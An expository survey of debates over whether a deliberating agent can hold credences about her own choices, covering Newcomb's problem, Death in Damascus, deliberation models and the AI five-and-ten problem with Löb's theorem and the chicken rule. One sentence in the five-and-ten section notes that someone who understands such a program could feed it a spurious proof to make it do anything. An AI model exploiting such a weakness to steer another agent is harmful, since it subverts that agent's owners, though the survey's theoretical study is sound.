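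Levi also applied the strong thesis to Newcomb's problem. Ruth has two boxes in front of her. She can see 1,000 dollars in one, and the other is closed. She may take just the closed box or both. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Causal decision theorists, who care about what an act causes, usually say she should take both, since her choice can't change what is in the boxes. Under Jeffrey's theory, also known as evidential decision theory, it seems she should take only the closed box, because doing so is good evidence that the million is there.

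Levi denied that this is a proper decision problem. The usual story gives the predictor's reliability as the probability of a choice given the prediction. Suppose Ruth is 90% likely to take one box if the predictor predicted that she would, and 10% likely if it predicted that she would take both. To work out the value of taking one box, she needs the reverse probability, that the predictor foresaw one box given that she takes one. That depends on how likely she thinks each prediction was to begin with. If she thinks they were equally likely, the answer is 90%. If she gives the one-box prediction a 10% chance, the answer is 50%.

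But any probability she assigns to the prediction also implies an act-credence. If she thinks the two predictions were equally likely, her credence that she will take one box is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.5. If she gives the one-box prediction a 10% chance, that credence is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. If she can't have these act-credences, she can't do the calculation that recommends taking one box.

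The storyteller can get round this by saying outright that 90% of the people who took one box found a million in it, and 10% of those who took both. These probabilities are conditional on the act, so the strong thesis allows them. Ruth mustn't be given both kinds, however. Rabinowicz points out that conditional probabilities running in both directions can fix the unconditional ones. Let a be her credence that she will take one box, and q her credence that the predictor foresaw it. If the predictor is 90% reliable in both directions, then:

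a = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)

q = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

The only solution is a = q = 0.5. Ruth would thus acquire a credence about her own act just by accepting two descriptions of the predictor's reliability.

Levi concluded that wherever Jeffrey's theory and causal decision theory disagree, both are in doubt. In his view, the sound theories are those, like Savage's and Fishburn's, that use only the probabilities of consequences given acts. Some causal decision theorists say their view is compatible with the strong thesis. Levi asked what the fuss was about if their theory always gives the same advice as Savage's.

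Rabinowicz thinks most of decision theory could survive even if the strong thesis were true. Expected utilities need only conditional probabilities, and Ruth can keep those if we stop requiring them to be calculated as ratios of other probabilities. Her credences would then have gaps, which are harmless as long as they could be filled consistently. Spohn had suggested much the same in 1978, and by 1996 Jeffrey himself accepted that a person's probabilities may have gaps.

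Jeffrey's original theory would still need repairs. He derived people's probabilities from a ranking of propositions by preference, and this ranking would need gaps too. Levi agrees that a theory using only conditional probabilities is safe. But he regards it as Fishburn's or Savage's theory, and thinks the strong thesis is important because it rules out the rival theories many philosophers prefer.

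### Games and plans

The strong thesis also posed a problem for a game theory result that Robert Aumann published in 1987. In a Nash equilibrium, the best-known solution to a game, each player's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. Aumann's correlated equilibrium also lets players coordinate through signals. For example, when two drivers meet at a junction with traffic lights, each does best to obey the lights as long as the other does.

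Aumann argued that players will reach a correlated equilibrium if they have a common prior and their rationality is common knowledge. A common prior means that they start with the same probabilities for every combination of acts. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Levi objected to both conditions. Suppose Ruth and Daniel must each go to the café or the pub without consulting the other, and they have this common prior:

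| | Daniel: café | Daniel: pub |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: café | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ruth: pub | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The top row adds up to a credence of 0.5 that Ruth will go to the café, which the strong thesis rules out. Common knowledge of rationality conflicts even with the weak thesis. If everyone knows that all the players are rational, Ruth knows that she is. If she can also work out that going to the pub would be irrational, she knows that she won't go there, and the pub is no longer an option.

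Rabinowicz agrees with Schick that game theorists can usually manage with a weaker condition. Ruth believes that Daniel is rational and that he believes she is rational, but she needs no opinion about whether he is right. To choose well she has to predict Daniel's choice, and she can do that without predicting her own. Rabinowicz has no similar replacement for the common prior and doesn't know whether Aumann's result could hold without it. Perhaps one could treat the prior as what the players believed before they began to deliberate. The strong thesis would allow that, though Levi thinks the players would have to give up the probabilities for their own acts once they started choosing.

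Levi drew another consequence for choices made in stages. Ruth must first decide whether to visit the team on Friday, and only later whether to take the job. Theorists often treat such a sequence as a single choice among complete plans, such as "visit, then accept if the team is friendly". Levi holds that the two problems are different. When Ruth is deciding about the visit, accepting the job is not yet an option, so she can predict her later choice and use that prediction to help her decide. If she were choosing a complete plan, the later choice would be part of what she was choosing now, and she could not predict it.

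The economist Peter Hammond had used the equivalence of the two problems to argue that a rational person must be able to rank all her options. Levi thought that people with conflicting values sometimes can't, and that this doesn't make them irrational. He could resist Hammond's argument by denying the equivalence.

An agent sometimes has to predict her own later choices to decide what to do now. In a game that Rabinowicz describes, two players, here called Ruth and Daniel, take turns. Ruth can stop at once, leaving both with 9, or continue. If she continues, Daniel can stop, leaving both with nothing, or pass the choice back to her. She then chooses between nothing for both and 10 for both. Even if she is sure that Daniel will pass the choice back, continuing is worthwhile only if she is more than 90% sure that she will choose the 10. If the strong thesis covered later choices, she couldn't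 have that credence. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise argues that Spohn's principle should apply only to acts the person can perform now, including those that continue into the future.

Sometimes, however, a person can't tell her present choice from a later one. Rabinowicz mentions the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. The driver has to turn off at the second exit, but when he reaches an exit he can't remember whether he has already passed one. To decide whether to turn off, he may need to estimate how likely he is to do so at the other exit. But he would be in the same state of mind there, so the estimate also applies to the choice he is making now. This is one of the few cases where Rabinowicz thinks the strong thesis might cause serious problems.

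### Spohn changes his mind

By 1999 Spohn had dropped the idea of extending his principle to future acts. He later made a larger change, to his view of Newcomb's problem. Since 1976 he had thought that one should take both boxes, but in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation* (Spohn, 2003) he showed how taking only one could be rational. He defended this at length in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012), while still calling himself a causal decision theorist.

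He began by restating his principle in terms of causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram drawn from the chooser's point of view has no arrows leading into her act, because such an arrow would require a probability for the act given its cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl similarly starts with an observer's diagram and cuts the arrows leading into the acts when the observer becomes an agent.

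Spohn then gave two reasons for doubting the principle. A person who adopts a plan can work out how likely she is to perform each act in it. She can also ask what causes her own acts, as she can with other people's, and she has more evidence about herself. So he proposed "reflexive" diagrams, which show the decision as well as the act it causes, and in which the agent has probabilities for both. By "decision" he means the whole combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

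The new diagrams make a difference when a decision has effects of its own. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks whether you have the intention, and you keep the money whether you drink or not. Since you will have no reason to drink tomorrow, it is hard to see how you could honestly intend to. Spohn answers that a decision made tonight causes both the scanner's reading and tomorrow's drinking. The two together are worth having, so you should decide to drink. If you have really decided, you will drink tomorrow without reconsidering.

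Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the predictor responds to Ruth's decision, then deciding to take one box leads both to the million being there and to her taking only that box. Spohn admits that the timing is awkward, because she seems to decide only when she is in front of the boxes, after the prediction. He suggests that she was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this by deliberating. Her commitment would be like people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they hold without ever having considered the matter. But if Ruth is only finding out what she has already decided, it's doubtful that she is deliberating in the sense that the strong thesis is about.

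Spohn's 2012 paper keeps his principle in a modified form. It says that someone who has formed an intention may also believe that she will carry it out, but this belief comes from the intention and has no part in forming it. To decide what to do now, she removes her present decision from the reflexive diagram and cuts the arrows into the acts that the decision controls. Those acts then have no probabilities, as before.

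In game theory, Spohn moved further from his 1977 position. In the prisoners' dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only correlated equilibrium.

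Spohn defined a new kind of solution, the dependency equilibrium, in which each player's act is best given the probabilities of the other player's acts conditional on that act. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of this game, and neither player does better in any other dependency equilibrium. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus develop the idea for players whose choices don't causally influence one another but are probabilistically dependent according to the players' beliefs. Each dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to every combination of acts. As with Aumann's common prior, the probability of a player's own act is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that include it. Spohn's 1977 rule would have excluded that probability from any model of the player's decision.

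## From 1978: models of agents whose beliefs about their own act shape the act

Spohn's simplest argument for leaving act-credences out of decision theory was that they make no difference to which act is best. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published an example in which act-credences do make a difference, at least to a causal decision theorist. Since then, philosophers have built models of agents who revise their act-credences as they deliberate, and AI researchers have studied programs that can prove facts about their own output. An agent with changing act-credences violates the strong thesis, and a program that proves what it will do violates even the weak one, so these models show what goes wrong, if anything, when the theses are violated.

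### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper adapted an old story. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces versions of it back to the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

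In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death writes his appointment book weeks ahead, using very reliable predictions of where people will be, and the man knows this. He will die only if he is in the city that Death has written down. Suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses. Survival is worth 10 to the man, and travelling to Aleppo costs him 1. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, uses the same payoffs:

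| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

An evidential decision theorist can easily conclude that the man should stay. His chance of surviving is 10% whether he stays or goes, but going also requires a journey, so staying is worth 1 and going is worth 0. The calculation requires no act-credences, only the probabilities of the consequences given each act, which Levi allowed.

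A causal decision theorist reasons that the man can't change what is in the book, so what matters is how likely it is, all in all, that the book says Aleppo. But that depends on what the man expects to do. If p is his credence that he will go to Aleppo, then:

P(book says Aleppo) = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Going: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8p) − 1 = 8 − 8p

Staying: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8p) = 1 + 8p

If the man is sure he will stay, p is 0 and going looks better, by 8 to 1. If he is sure he will go, p is 1 and staying looks better, by 9 to 0. So whichever act he settles on looks like a mistake. The two acts look equally good only when 8 − 8p = 1 + 8p, so p = 0.4375.

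So the man's act-credence affects which act is best, if the causal theorist's calculations are correct. A defender of the strong thesis can reply that they aren't. The probability that the book says Aleppo depends on the man's choice, just as the probability that Ruth's flat would be up for rent depended on hers. If he has no act-credence, he has no overall probability for what the book says either, so the instability does not arise.

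### Deliberation as a process

Ellery Eells, an American philosopher, wanted agents to know a good deal about themselves because he hoped this would rescue evidential decision theory. Khan explains his idea with an imaginary gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is a sign of the gene, so evidential decision theory seems to advise people to give up a harmless pleasure. Eells answered that the gene can influence a person's choice only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows what these are, the choice itself gives her no further evidence about the gene. If T is a complete description of her beliefs and desires, and C is her having the gene, then:

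P(smoke | T and C) = P(smoke | T and not-C)

Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle", after a thought experiment in which the chooser in Newcomb's problem feels a tickle in one finger exactly when the million is in the box. A chooser who feels the tickle learns nothing more about the money from her choice.

Eells's agent has to know herself well, but not too well. If she knows all her beliefs and desires and how she chooses, she may be able to work out what she will do. The other option then has a probability of 0, so she can't calculate its value given that she takes it without dividing by zero. A natural way to avoid this is to let her self-knowledge grow while she deliberates, and in 1984 Eells proposed a model in which it grows in steps.

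The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed the best-known model of this kind in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). At each moment, the agent compares the expected utilities of her options and becomes more confident that she will do the better one. This gives her new evidence about anything correlated with her act, so she recalculates the expected utilities and adjusts her confidence again. In the version Khan describes, her confidence changes in proportion to the difference between the two expected utilities.

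Suppose the man in Damascus begins by thinking he will probably stay, with p at 0.2, and at each step changes p by a tenth of the difference:

| Step | p | Value of going | Value of staying | Change in p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 6.40 | 2.60 | +0.380 |
| 2 | 0.580 | 3.36 | 5.64 | −0.228 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 5.18 | 3.82 | +0.137 |
| 4 | 0.489 | 4.09 | 4.91 | −0.082 |

He overshoots every time, but by less and less, and ends up at 0.4375. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, but it affects whether and how he gets there. If he changed p by a twentieth of the difference, he would approach 0.4375 steadily from below. If he changed it by an eighth, he would swing between 0.2 and 0.675 for ever. Armendt notes that an agent who adjusts continuously will reach the balancing point without swinging, and that one who adjusts in steps can be sure of reaching it if her adjustments shrink enough over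 time.

At 0.4375, going and staying are both worth 4.5, so the man has no reason to change his mind again, but he still hasn't decided. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes treats this final state of indecision as just having certain credences about what one will do. On that reading, the man has a credence of 0.4375 that he will go to Aleppo, but he need not go with that probability, for instance by tossing a weighted coin. Armendt advises someone in this position to pick either option, since they are tied.

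In other problems, such as Newcomb's, the process does end in certainty. A causal decision theorist still prefers taking both boxes however confident she becomes that she will take them. Her deliberation ends when her act-credence reaches 1, as we would expect if the weak thesis is true. The model counts against the strong thesis, because it gives the agent an act-credence at every step without contradiction. This doesn't settle whether p is really a credence.

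Khan describes Simon Huttegger's later attempt to complete Eells's project with Skyrms's methods. As Huttegger's agent learns her own beliefs and desires, she gradually stops treating her act as evidence about the world, and so comes to agree with the causal decision theorist. Khan shows that this happens in Newcomb's problem whatever path her beliefs take. In Death in Damascus, the result depends on the path, and reconciling evidential and causal decision theory requires more questionable assumptions.

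### When to stop deliberating

A person's act-credence changes during deliberation, so her choice can depend on when she acts on it. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan described Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. She values hitting him at 10, missing him at −10, and not shooting at 0. She is a good shot and doubts that she will go through with it. But she knows that most people who attempt murder have a brain lesion that also ruins their aim. She thinks she probably won't shoot, and therefore that she probably doesn't have the lesion, so according to causal decision theory she should shoot. Egan thought this was plainly wrong.

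Armendt answers that the advice was right only for Mary's first beliefs. Once she notices that she is inclined to shoot, she has reason to think she has the lesion, and by the same theory she should not shoot. If she then becomes confident that she won't shoot, shooting looks good again. Armendt thinks Egan's intuition comes from taking one step of this deliberation and stopping there for no particular reason.

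Armendt thinks the theory gives correct advice at every moment, based on whatever the agent believes at the time. Frank Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational person is always already at the balancing point. James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, thinks a person should use all the free information she can get before choosing, and that her own deliberation keeps supplying it until she reaches that point. Armendt replies that thinking is rarely free; the man in Damascus, for example, has only until tomorrow. Theorists still disagree about such cases. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) finds possible instability in a version of Newcomb's problem with insurance, though he thinks there are reasonable ways to resolve it.

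Waiting for the balancing point doesn't remove every oddity. The man's credence that he will survive is 10% throughout, since Death is right 90% of the time whatever he does. Yet at the balancing point of 0.4375, he evaluates going as if it gave him a 55% chance of survival and staying as if it gave him 45%. According to the web entry *death in damascus*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a related objection with Joyce at a conference in Cambridge in 2015. Suppose travel is free, so that the balancing point is 0.5, and someone offers the man a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. If he can buy it as part of his choice of city, he will value it at $5.50 and buy it, even though it will almost never pay if Death is almost never wrong. The problem seems to lie in how causal decision theory values acts rather than in act-credences themselves, because the man's own act-credences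 give him the correct 10%.

### Joyce on self-fulfilling beliefs

Skyrms's agent revises her beliefs about what she will do without learning anything about the outside world. Joyce suspected that this was people's real objection to credences about one's own acts, since beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence. He answered the objection in a 2002 reply to Levi, which Liu and Price discuss in detail in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019).

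Joyce distinguishes deciding to do something from doing it. Ruth believes that accepting the job is under her control, so she is sure that she will accept if she decides to. Her evidence about whether she will accept therefore all comes from evidence about what she will decide. Under the right conditions, her beliefs about what she will decide make themselves true. Joyce took this idea from the philosopher David Velleman, who argued that if believing something would make it true, and believing the opposite would make the opposite true, a person is free to believe either, because she will have evidence for whichever she believes.

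In Joyce's model of deliberation, Ruth becomes more confident that she will decide to accept as accepting comes to look better to her, and less confident as it comes to look worse. She has decided once she is certain. Joyce concedes that adjusting her confidence this way would be wishful thinking if her beliefs about her decision weren't self-fulfilling. Because they are, a rise in her confidence is itself evidence that she will accept.

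Joyce (2007) argued in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions. According to Liu and Price, he called this "the evidential autonomy thesis". It holds that a person who is deliberating, and regards herself as free, need not base her beliefs about her present options on the evidence she had beforehand. Ruth may therefore set aside Daniel's 70% and the two earlier job offers he based it on, but only in her beliefs about the choice she is now making.

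Joyce also agreed with Levi that act-credences do not help justify a choice. He thought it was always a mistake to argue "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A". But he saw no need to ban act-credences to prevent this mistake, as long as an act's probability is not used to calculate any act's expected utility. He kept them because he thought they were needed to explain how a person's deliberation causes her to act, and what it is for her to regard an act as under her control.

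Death in Damascus seems to break this rule. When p is 0.2, the man is unlikely to go to Aleppo, and he concludes that he should go. But he reaches that conclusion by inferring that the book probably says Damascus. If a spy had told him that it did, he would have reached the same conclusion without considering what he was likely to do. So the rule holds if it forbids only treating an act's likelihood as a reason for or against it, and allows the likelihood to count as evidence about something else. Joyce's requirement that the probability stay out of the calculation needs a similar qualification, since p affects the value of going as evidence of what the book says.

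Liu and Price argue that Joyce's rule and his evidential autonomy thesis concede Levi's main point. They ask why "I am likely to accept, so I should" is bad reasoning, since a person might do something to prove her own prediction right, which would be a little self-satisfied but not absurd. They answer that while Ruth is deliberating, her confidence that she will accept comes from her reasons for accepting, so it can't be one of those reasons. They connect this with "transparency", the idea that people ordinarily answer questions about their own minds by looking at the world. On their reading, Levi denied only that a deliberating agent can predict her act from ordinary evidence, and Joyce agrees that she may disregard such evidence. Levi would call Joyce's self-fulfilling belief an intention.

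This argument has considerable merit, but it leaves less of the strong thesis than Levi wanted. Joyce says Ruth *need not* follow the earlier evidence, which allows her to follow it. Liu and Price think he should have said that she can't. They also accept that a person who deliberates in several steps can notice a half-formed intention and form an act-credence from it. Death in Damascus depends on exactly this credence. The man notices that he is leaning towards Aleppo, takes this as evidence that he will go there, and revises his opinion about what is written in the book. Liu and Price defend the narrower claim that at each step he decides what to do by weighing reasons, without consulting a prediction of what he will do.

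They also warn that building a model with act-credences is trivially easy. If Ruth carries a digital assistant that estimates what she will do from her purchases, bookings and "likes", she and the assistant together have a probability for her accepting the job, even if Ruth alone doesn't. Whether the pair counts as an agent then depends partly on how we define "agent".

### The five-and-ten problem

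In these philosophical models, certainty comes at the end of deliberation. A program that can reason about its own code might become certain before it has properly compared its options. AI researchers illustrate this with a simple choice, which *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) sets out in detail. A program can take a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and its goal is to get as much money as possible.

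The program has a complete description of its situation, including its own code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This seems safe, since the ten is worth more.

Yet the agent takes the five if it searches for long enough. Let S be the statement "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

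1. Suppose S has a proof. Then the program will find it and take the five, since 5 is more than 0.
2. If it takes the five, it gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true too.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The program can follow this reasoning, so it can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
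6. So it finds a proof of S and takes the five.

The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a surprising result that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that a system of proof can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove.

His proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then S is true". If L has a proof, the system can also prove that L has a proof, and S follows from these two results, so S has a proof too. By step 4, if S has a proof, S is true. Therefore, if L has a proof, S is true. This is L itself, so the system has now proved L. It can then prove that L has a proof, and S follows.

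The program makes no mistake in logic. The statement that it gets nothing if it takes the ten is true, but only because it never takes the ten. The statement that it gets a million if it takes the ten is true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call the program's proof a "spurious proof". More thinking doesn't help, because the program made the statement it proved true by acting on it.

The same problem appears with probabilities. If the program is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of getting 10 given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined. Levi held that an act stops being an option once the agent is certain she won't do it. Here taking the ten is still on the program's list of options, but the program no longer has a sensible way to evaluate it.

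Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their program takes the ten by default and takes the five only if it finds a proof. If it took whichever note the first proof favoured, the result would depend on the order in which it searched, and an order that leads it to the five may be easy to find. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, the forum user cousin_it (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), which AI researchers had been discussing online. cousin_it describes a program that takes any act if it receives a valid proof that the act is best, and shows how to supply such a proof for an act that pays 5 when another pays 10.

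This could also happen by accident. Suppose the environment runs a long and complicated calculation before paying out the 10. A genuine proof that the larger payment is better has to include the whole calculation, but the spurious proof can leave it out. A program that looks for short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one. If the calculation ends in a payment of 0, the program could even make the right choice because of the spurious proof.

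Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and processing speed. The problem can therefore arise for real programs, as well as for imaginary ones that can search for ever.

The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* gives a simpler case. Someone adopts the rule "if I can prove that I will do this terrible thing, I will do it, and otherwise I will drink coffee". A proof that he will do it would make him do it, so by Löb's theorem he can prove that he will, and he does the terrible thing. The post concludes that proving you will do something is not a good reason to do it. This is Joyce's rule with proof in place of likelihood, and the case clearly shows the harm in breaking it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that anyone who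 understands a program of this kind could use such a proof to make it do anything.

### The chicken rule

One remedy is to add an instruction, before all the others, that if the agent can prove it will not do some act, it must do that act at once. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe".

Suppose the program proves that it won't take the ten. The rule then makes it take the ten. The program can check its own steps, so it can also prove that it does take the ten, which contradicts the first proof. If its system of proof is consistent, the program can never prove that it won't take the ten, and by the same argument it can never prove that it won't take the five. With only two options, proving that it will take one note would also prove that it won't take the other, so it can't prove in advance which note it will take.

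This also blocks the spurious proof. From the description of its situation, the program can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets 10. If it could also prove that it gets 0 if it takes the ten, it could prove that it won't take the ten, and it can't prove that. So it compares 10 with 5 and takes the ten.

Fred Schmidlap followed much the same rule when he defied his book's prediction about his socks. But a consistent program with the chicken rule never defies a prediction this way, because it never finds a proof that would trigger the rule.

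An outside observer who assumes that the program's system is consistent can work all this out and predict that the program will take the ten. The program can't use the same argument, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. So, as with Ruth and Daniel, the observer can be certain of something that the chooser can't yet be certain of, though both have the same description of the situation.

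The chicken rule makes a program satisfy a version of the weak thesis, with proof in place of certainty. Ginet thought the meaning of "decide" ruled out knowing one's own decision beforehand. The five-and-ten program can prove what it will do and then does it, so such knowledge is possible here, unless one denies that the program decides anything. But the program chooses badly, which gives a practical argument for the weak thesis, since an agent that knows too early what it will do may be unable to judge the alternatives fairly. The argument doesn't extend to the strong thesis, because a program that can't prove it will take the ten might still be 99% confident that it will.

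Some researchers doubt that the chicken rule is necessary. In the forum discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, the proposed program has no such rule, but it still can't prove what it will do. It would first have to prove that its own search will find nothing, which Gödel's theorem prevents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) attributes the problem to the logic. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on a few standard logics of knowledge and belief, and the paper shows that these become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. For example, if an agent knows, for every statement, that the statement is true if she knows it, then by Löb's theorem she knows every statement, including the false ones. The paper offers two replacement logics in which this doesn't happen.

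For agents that learn probabilities, the counterpart of the chicken rule is to try every act occasionally. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns agents that estimate the probabilities of mathematical statements by pooling the bets of many simulated traders. A rich enough trader can bet that an act would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the act, so the trader never loses the bet and can make it again in the next round. If the agent instead takes every act with a small probability, it gets some data about acts it would normally avoid.

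An agent designed in this way gives each of its options a probability above zero and uses those probabilities to evaluate the options, which the strong thesis forbids. Levi could reply that the agent should start with the probabilities of results given acts, which need no act-credences, but a learning agent first has to acquire them. The method sometimes makes the agent do something foolish on purpose. It can also mislead the agent, because an act taken at random may not have the same results as one the agent chose. If the man in Damascus went to Aleppo on the toss of a coin, Death might not have foreseen it, and the man would learn little from surviving about what happens to people who decide to go.

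## 2002 to 2007: Rabinowicz's objections and Levi's reply

Models such as Skyrms's use act-credences without contradiction, but they don't show where, if anywhere, the arguments against act-credences go wrong. In 2002 Rabinowicz examined those arguments one at a time, and Levi replied in 2007 in a collection for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday. For most of his discussion, Rabinowicz grants that a credence is a betting rate and asks whether the strong thesis follows even on that assumption.

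### Whether Ruth will do what she has bet on

Spohn had argued that Ruth should buy a bet on A whenever the net gain makes A her best option, whatever the odds. In the earlier example she prefers B by 4 units, so she should buy a bet on A that costs 95 and pays 100. Rabinowicz objects that this is a good buy only if she then does A. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that she would. Compared with simply doing B, she would be 1 unit better off if she did A and 95 worse off if she didn't:

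0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 95 = −8.6

Ruth would have to be about 99% sure of doing A before the bet was worth buying. For the bet that costs 10 and pays 15, which has the same net gain, 91% would be enough. So once she has any doubt about what she will do, the price matters, though Spohn had said it was irrelevant.

Her control over A guarantees only that she will do A if she decides to, and buying a bet on A is not the same as deciding to do it, so control alone cannot make her sure of doing A. She could be sure if she were certain of choosing rationally, since the bet has made A the best thing to do. But if she is certain of choosing rationally and can work out which act is rational, she is certain which act she will choose. The weak thesis says that a deliberating agent has no such certainty, and the strong thesis entails the weak one. On this reading, Spohn's argument for the strong thesis requires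 that thesis to be false.

A defender can repair the argument by assuming that Ruth thinks it only likely, not certain, that she would do A if she bought the bet, and that the gain is large enough to make the bet worth buying. Before anyone mentions a bet, she thinks A unlikely, because she prefers B. When someone offers her the bet, she expects to buy it and then do A, so she now thinks A likely. A betting rate should reflect a disposition she had before the offer, and it can't do that if the offer changes her credence.

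### Bets that the bettor forgets

Rabinowicz answers that the repaired argument proves too much. Suppose Ruth thinks it 80% likely that she will buy a car next year. Someone then offers her a bet that pays a large sum if she doesn't. She expects to take the bet and go without the car, so the offer immediately lowers her credence. By the repaired argument's reasoning, she never had a credence of 80%, and she can't have a credence about any of her future acts.

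He also reaches this conclusion in another way. Taking the bet would be one of Ruth's present options, and it would affect how likely she is to buy the car. The formula that turned her 66% for the flat into an act-credence would therefore turn her credence about the car into a credence that she will take the bet. The strong thesis forbids that credence. Levi rejects the claim that people can't predict their future acts, though a few philosophers might accept it.

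A defender of the repaired argument could imagine that Ruth forgets the bet as soon as she has made it and learns about it again only after the year is over. The bet stays in force but can't influence her in the meantime, so the offer doesn't change her 80% probability, and the price she would accept measures that probability.

The same device might also work for the choice she is making now. The bet on A that she would take if she were going to forget it at once would then measure her act-credence, and the argument that she has none would fail. The defender can reply that if Ruth decides about the bet and about A at the same moment, she has no time to forget the bet. If she forgets it before choosing, it is a bet on a later choice.

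Nobody can place bets like these, but betting theorists already rely on fictions, such as a bookmaker who has no inside information or a machine that generates offers at random. Rabinowicz lets the defender say that one more fiction is harmless as long as it is logically possible. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, think that the more outlandish the idealisation, the harder it is to maintain the definition of credences as betting rates. The defender needs that definition, because if bets are only evidence of credences, the lack of a suitable bet doesn't show the lack of a credence.

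### The motorist

Levi treated Ruth's decisions about the bet and the act as a single decision, which is natural if she makes both at the same moment. In his example, she loses nothing by paying 5 for a bet that pays 5 if she does A, the better act, provided that she also does A, so he inferred that her betting rate for A is 1.

Rabinowicz agrees that Ruth would accept the combination but denies that she would therefore accept the bet. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle. The motorist is willing to swerve into another lane without accelerating, though he would rather do both. But if he has any doubt that he will swerve, he isn't willing to accelerate. The bet, like accelerating, is safe only in combination with something else. If Ruth might do B after all, she can only lose by paying 5 for a chance to win 5. Rabinowicz says her betting rate for A depends on the bet on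 A that she would take "period", not the one she would take together with A.

Levi replied that this doubt doesn't arise in his example. By hypothesis, buying the bet and doing A is a single option, and an act counts as an option only if Ruth is sure she will carry it out if she chooses it. If the bet were considered on its own, Ruth's only options would be to take it or refuse it, and she would be predicting whether she does A or B, not choosing between them. Her preference for A would give her no reason to buy the bet, unless she indulged in wishful thinking, and the price she would pay would show how likely she thought A was. Levi had no objection to act-predictions of this kind, because Ruth isn't deliberating about A when she makes them. He thought that the objection, if anything, supported his thesis. He also denied that Ruth has a betting rate "period", since what she would pay depends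 on what she knows and which choices she faces.

Levi slightly misdescribes the objection. He takes Rabinowicz to worry that Ruth might choose the combination and fail to carry it out, but Rabinowicz worries that she might take the bet and then not decide on A. Levi's reply still poses a problem for Rabinowicz. If Ruth settles both matters at once, she has nothing left to doubt, and if she leaves A for later, Levi can say that A isn't part of her present choice. Rabinowicz had foreseen something like this and called it "convincing as far as it goes". He admits that if every credence is a betting rate, a deliberating agent has no credences about her options, but he concludes that not every credence is a betting rate.

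Rabinowicz also has an objection about ties. Suppose A and C are both worth 10. By Levi's reasoning, Ruth loses nothing if she pays 5 for a bet that pays 5 on A and does A, or if she pays the same for a bet on C and does C. Her betting rates for A and C would both be 1, which is incoherent because she can't do both. If this is right, Levi could have reached the strong thesis without the weak thesis. Levi answered that no rational person would pay the full price for both bets. In his view, the tie fixes a betting rate of 1 for doing either A or C, but not what she would pay for a bet on A alone.

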